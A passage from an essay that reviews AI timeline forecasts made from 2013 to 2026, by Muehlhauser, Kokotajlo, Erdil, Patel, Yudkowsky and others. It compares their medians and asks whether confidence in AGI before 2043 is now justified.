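Automating AI research is also different from reaching AGI. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering involved within a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) argues that this will make experiments far easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much faster progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. If supplying those abilities takes a new idea, part of the remaining work is still what Armstrong and Sotala called insight, and nobody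 can predict when it will come.

Taxiing has plausibly begun for the automation of coding. For AGI, which is what Fallenstein and Mennen meant, it probably has not begun as of December 2026, because informed people still disagree by more than a decade about how much longer AGI will take. But it is now a close call, and a forecaster who gave taxiing a 19% chance of starting by 2026 was much better prepared for that than one who gave it 1%.

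### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo's own forecasts have changed a lot. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, five years later than Muehlhauser's 2013 median. It fell to about 2050 in early 2020, to 2030 by November of that year, and to 2027 at the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had risen to late 2030. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that he had moved it about a year and a half earlier because AI had improved at coding faster than he expected.

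His distribution was wide even when its median was early. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (30 December 2025), he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050. His colleague Eli Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

After METR's report, everyone who worked on the group's November update expected AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

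Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He had watched AI advance in fields where people can check the answers, such as mathematics, and concluded that AI research would follow. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

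Ege Erdil, who had worked with Sevilla on Laplace's rule and was now at Google DeepMind, expected a longer wait. His median for full automation was 2040, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about what happens once AI does the research. Better AI could use a fixed stock of computers more efficiently and so produce still better AI. Erdil thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that this loop would run long enough to cause an explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

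Surveys give later dates, although these have also been moving earlier. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The medians are 69 years apart even though the two events sound almost alike. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that, in the nine months before spring 2026, experts and people with strong forecasting records had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

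Forecasters also predict very different events. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses a forecast that Anthropic sent to the US government in March 2025. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", which it defined as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs, so the milestone that sounds harder might come first.

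### Is confidence in AGI before 2043 justified now?

In a 2013 essay, Muehlhauser warned against confidence that AGI would arrive before 2043 or after 2113. The table shows the probability some recent forecasts give to AGI arriving before 2043. The figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that probability rises linearly between the dates they published, which probably makes them too low.

| Forecast | Event | Chance before 2043 |
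|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | AGI | about 76% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | about 58% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | full automation | a little over 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | better than humans at every task | under 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | every occupation automatable | under 50% |

If "confident" means more than 70% sure, Kokotajlo was already confident in December 2025, and his group's November forecast was even more so. This doesn't contradict Muehlhauser's essay, which described what the evidence of 2013 could support.

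The evidence bearing on his reasons has since changed. In 2013 he could only list things that might speed up AI research, but in 2026 METR could estimate how much AI was speeding it up. Forecasters also now have a short track record on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

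That record mostly concerns AI's performance on particular tests, and forecasters who agree about the tests can still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, for whom a large part of the disagreement is over how much benchmark results indicate about progress toward human-level AI.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also leave out any deliberate slowdown, whereas Muehlhauser listed reluctance to continue as something that might disrupt progress. Suppose someone gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2043 if nobody stops the work, and a 20% chance if governments or companies impose a long halt. Their overall probability stays above 70% as long as they put the chance of a halt below one in three, but to be more than 90% sure, they would have to put it below 7%. That is hard to defend when Christiano and the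 AI Futures Project are both calling for a pause.

In 2026, someone who finds the evidence of acceleration persuasive can reasonably be 70% confident that AGI will arrive before 2043, but not 90% confident. Erdil knows the same evidence and still gives about even odds that full automation will come after 2040.

### What Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and MIRI said later

Muehlhauser reviewed the subject again for Open Philanthropy in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (October 2015). He wrote that people knew "very little" about when human-level AI would arrive. His 70% interval was about 10 to 120 years, or 2025 to 2135, though he warned that on another day he might say 15 to 90 years. He suggested defining human-level AI more precisely as a machine that could learn 95% of occupations within six months and match the median worker, at up to 10,000 times the cost.

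He was also confident that no such machine would arrive within ten years, and he was right. He admitted that this was partly a gut judgment about how far AI systems of the time fell short.

Muehlhauser's 2013 essay listed, among possible disruptions, a tipping point in incentives, after which even small improvements in AI would be worth large sums and so attract more investment. He later thought this had arguably been happening as he wrote, and that he had missed it. He quoted the Berkeley AI scientist Stuart Russell, who thought industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. Muehlhauser still kept a very wide interval for AGI's arrival. He had found that people's predicted dates rarely moved when he changed their minds about one part of their reasoning, and he suspected the same might be true of him.

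In 2021 Yudkowsky was still arguing that people can predict that AGI will arrive, but not when. He thought its eventual arrival was a fairly safe prediction because human brains prove that general intelligence is possible and researchers keep making progress. But he argued that people almost never predict the timing of a new invention correctly until about two years beforehand, and often not even then. He added that a wide distribution describes what one person doesn't know, so that person can't use it to call a better-informed forecaster overconfident.

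By this standard, Muehlhauser's limits could not have applied to everyone forever. Kokotajlo and his colleagues may know enough to be more confident than anyone could reasonably have been in 2013. Their November forecast is also for an event about a year away, and such predictions sometimes succeed at that range.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, still gave no date when they published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they compare themselves to Leo Szilard, who in 1939 could warn the US government about nuclear weapons but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also note that the estimate for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would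 win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so that July.

Yudkowsky and Soares take these surprises as a reason to act soon, because by the time anyone knows when AGI will arrive, it may be too late for governments to respond. If they are right, the AI progress that precedes AGI will give people little or no useful warning.

### Were the forecasts too wide or too late?

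It was reasonable for the 2013 forecasts to be wide. In a 2023 post looking back, Aaronson still knew of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. Neural networks had improved since about 2012 mainly because people made them larger, while Yudkowsky seemed to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Misha Belkin, a learning theorist who commented on the post, recalled that the theory of the time suggested such progress was impossible with any foreseeable method, and that new methods might have taken 100 or 1,000 years.

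Aaronson nevertheless thought he had made a mistake. He had demanded evidence only from people who predicted a dramatic change, and had in practice assumed that things would stay much the same, which his stated uncertainty didn't justify. If in 2009 he thought waits of tens, hundreds and thousands of years equally likely, he should have given AGI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, which is high enough to justify planning for it.

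The medians look worse. Muehlhauser's median of 2065 is 25 years later than that of Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters quoted here, and Shulman's 2080 is 40 years later. Yudkowsky's 2035 and the 2040 median from Müller and Bostrom's survey are both close to the middle of the recent forecasts. Muehlhauser thought such surveys reached too many optimists, but anyone who corrected for that by adding a couple of decades probably made the forecast worse.

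Forecasts based on computer hardware have also held up better than the MIRI writers expected. The AI Futures Project notes that Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. But Moravec used the same method to predict 2010, and in 1999 moved his date to 2040. The AI researcher Peter Norvig, another of Aaronson's commenters, thought some of Kurzweil's predictions assumed little more than that a curve would stay exponential, but he had come to trust them more than his own.

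The late medians reflected mistakes as well as bad luck. In January 2013 Shulman saw no acceleration in vision and speech software, just as neural networks were starting to improve quickly, and a few months later Muehlhauser missed the surge of investment. Both could have put more weight on early dates while remaining just as uncertain. Still, AGI has not arrived, and if a long halt or a missing idea delays it until the 2060s, Muehlhauser's date will have been more accurate than nearly all the forecasts made in 2026.
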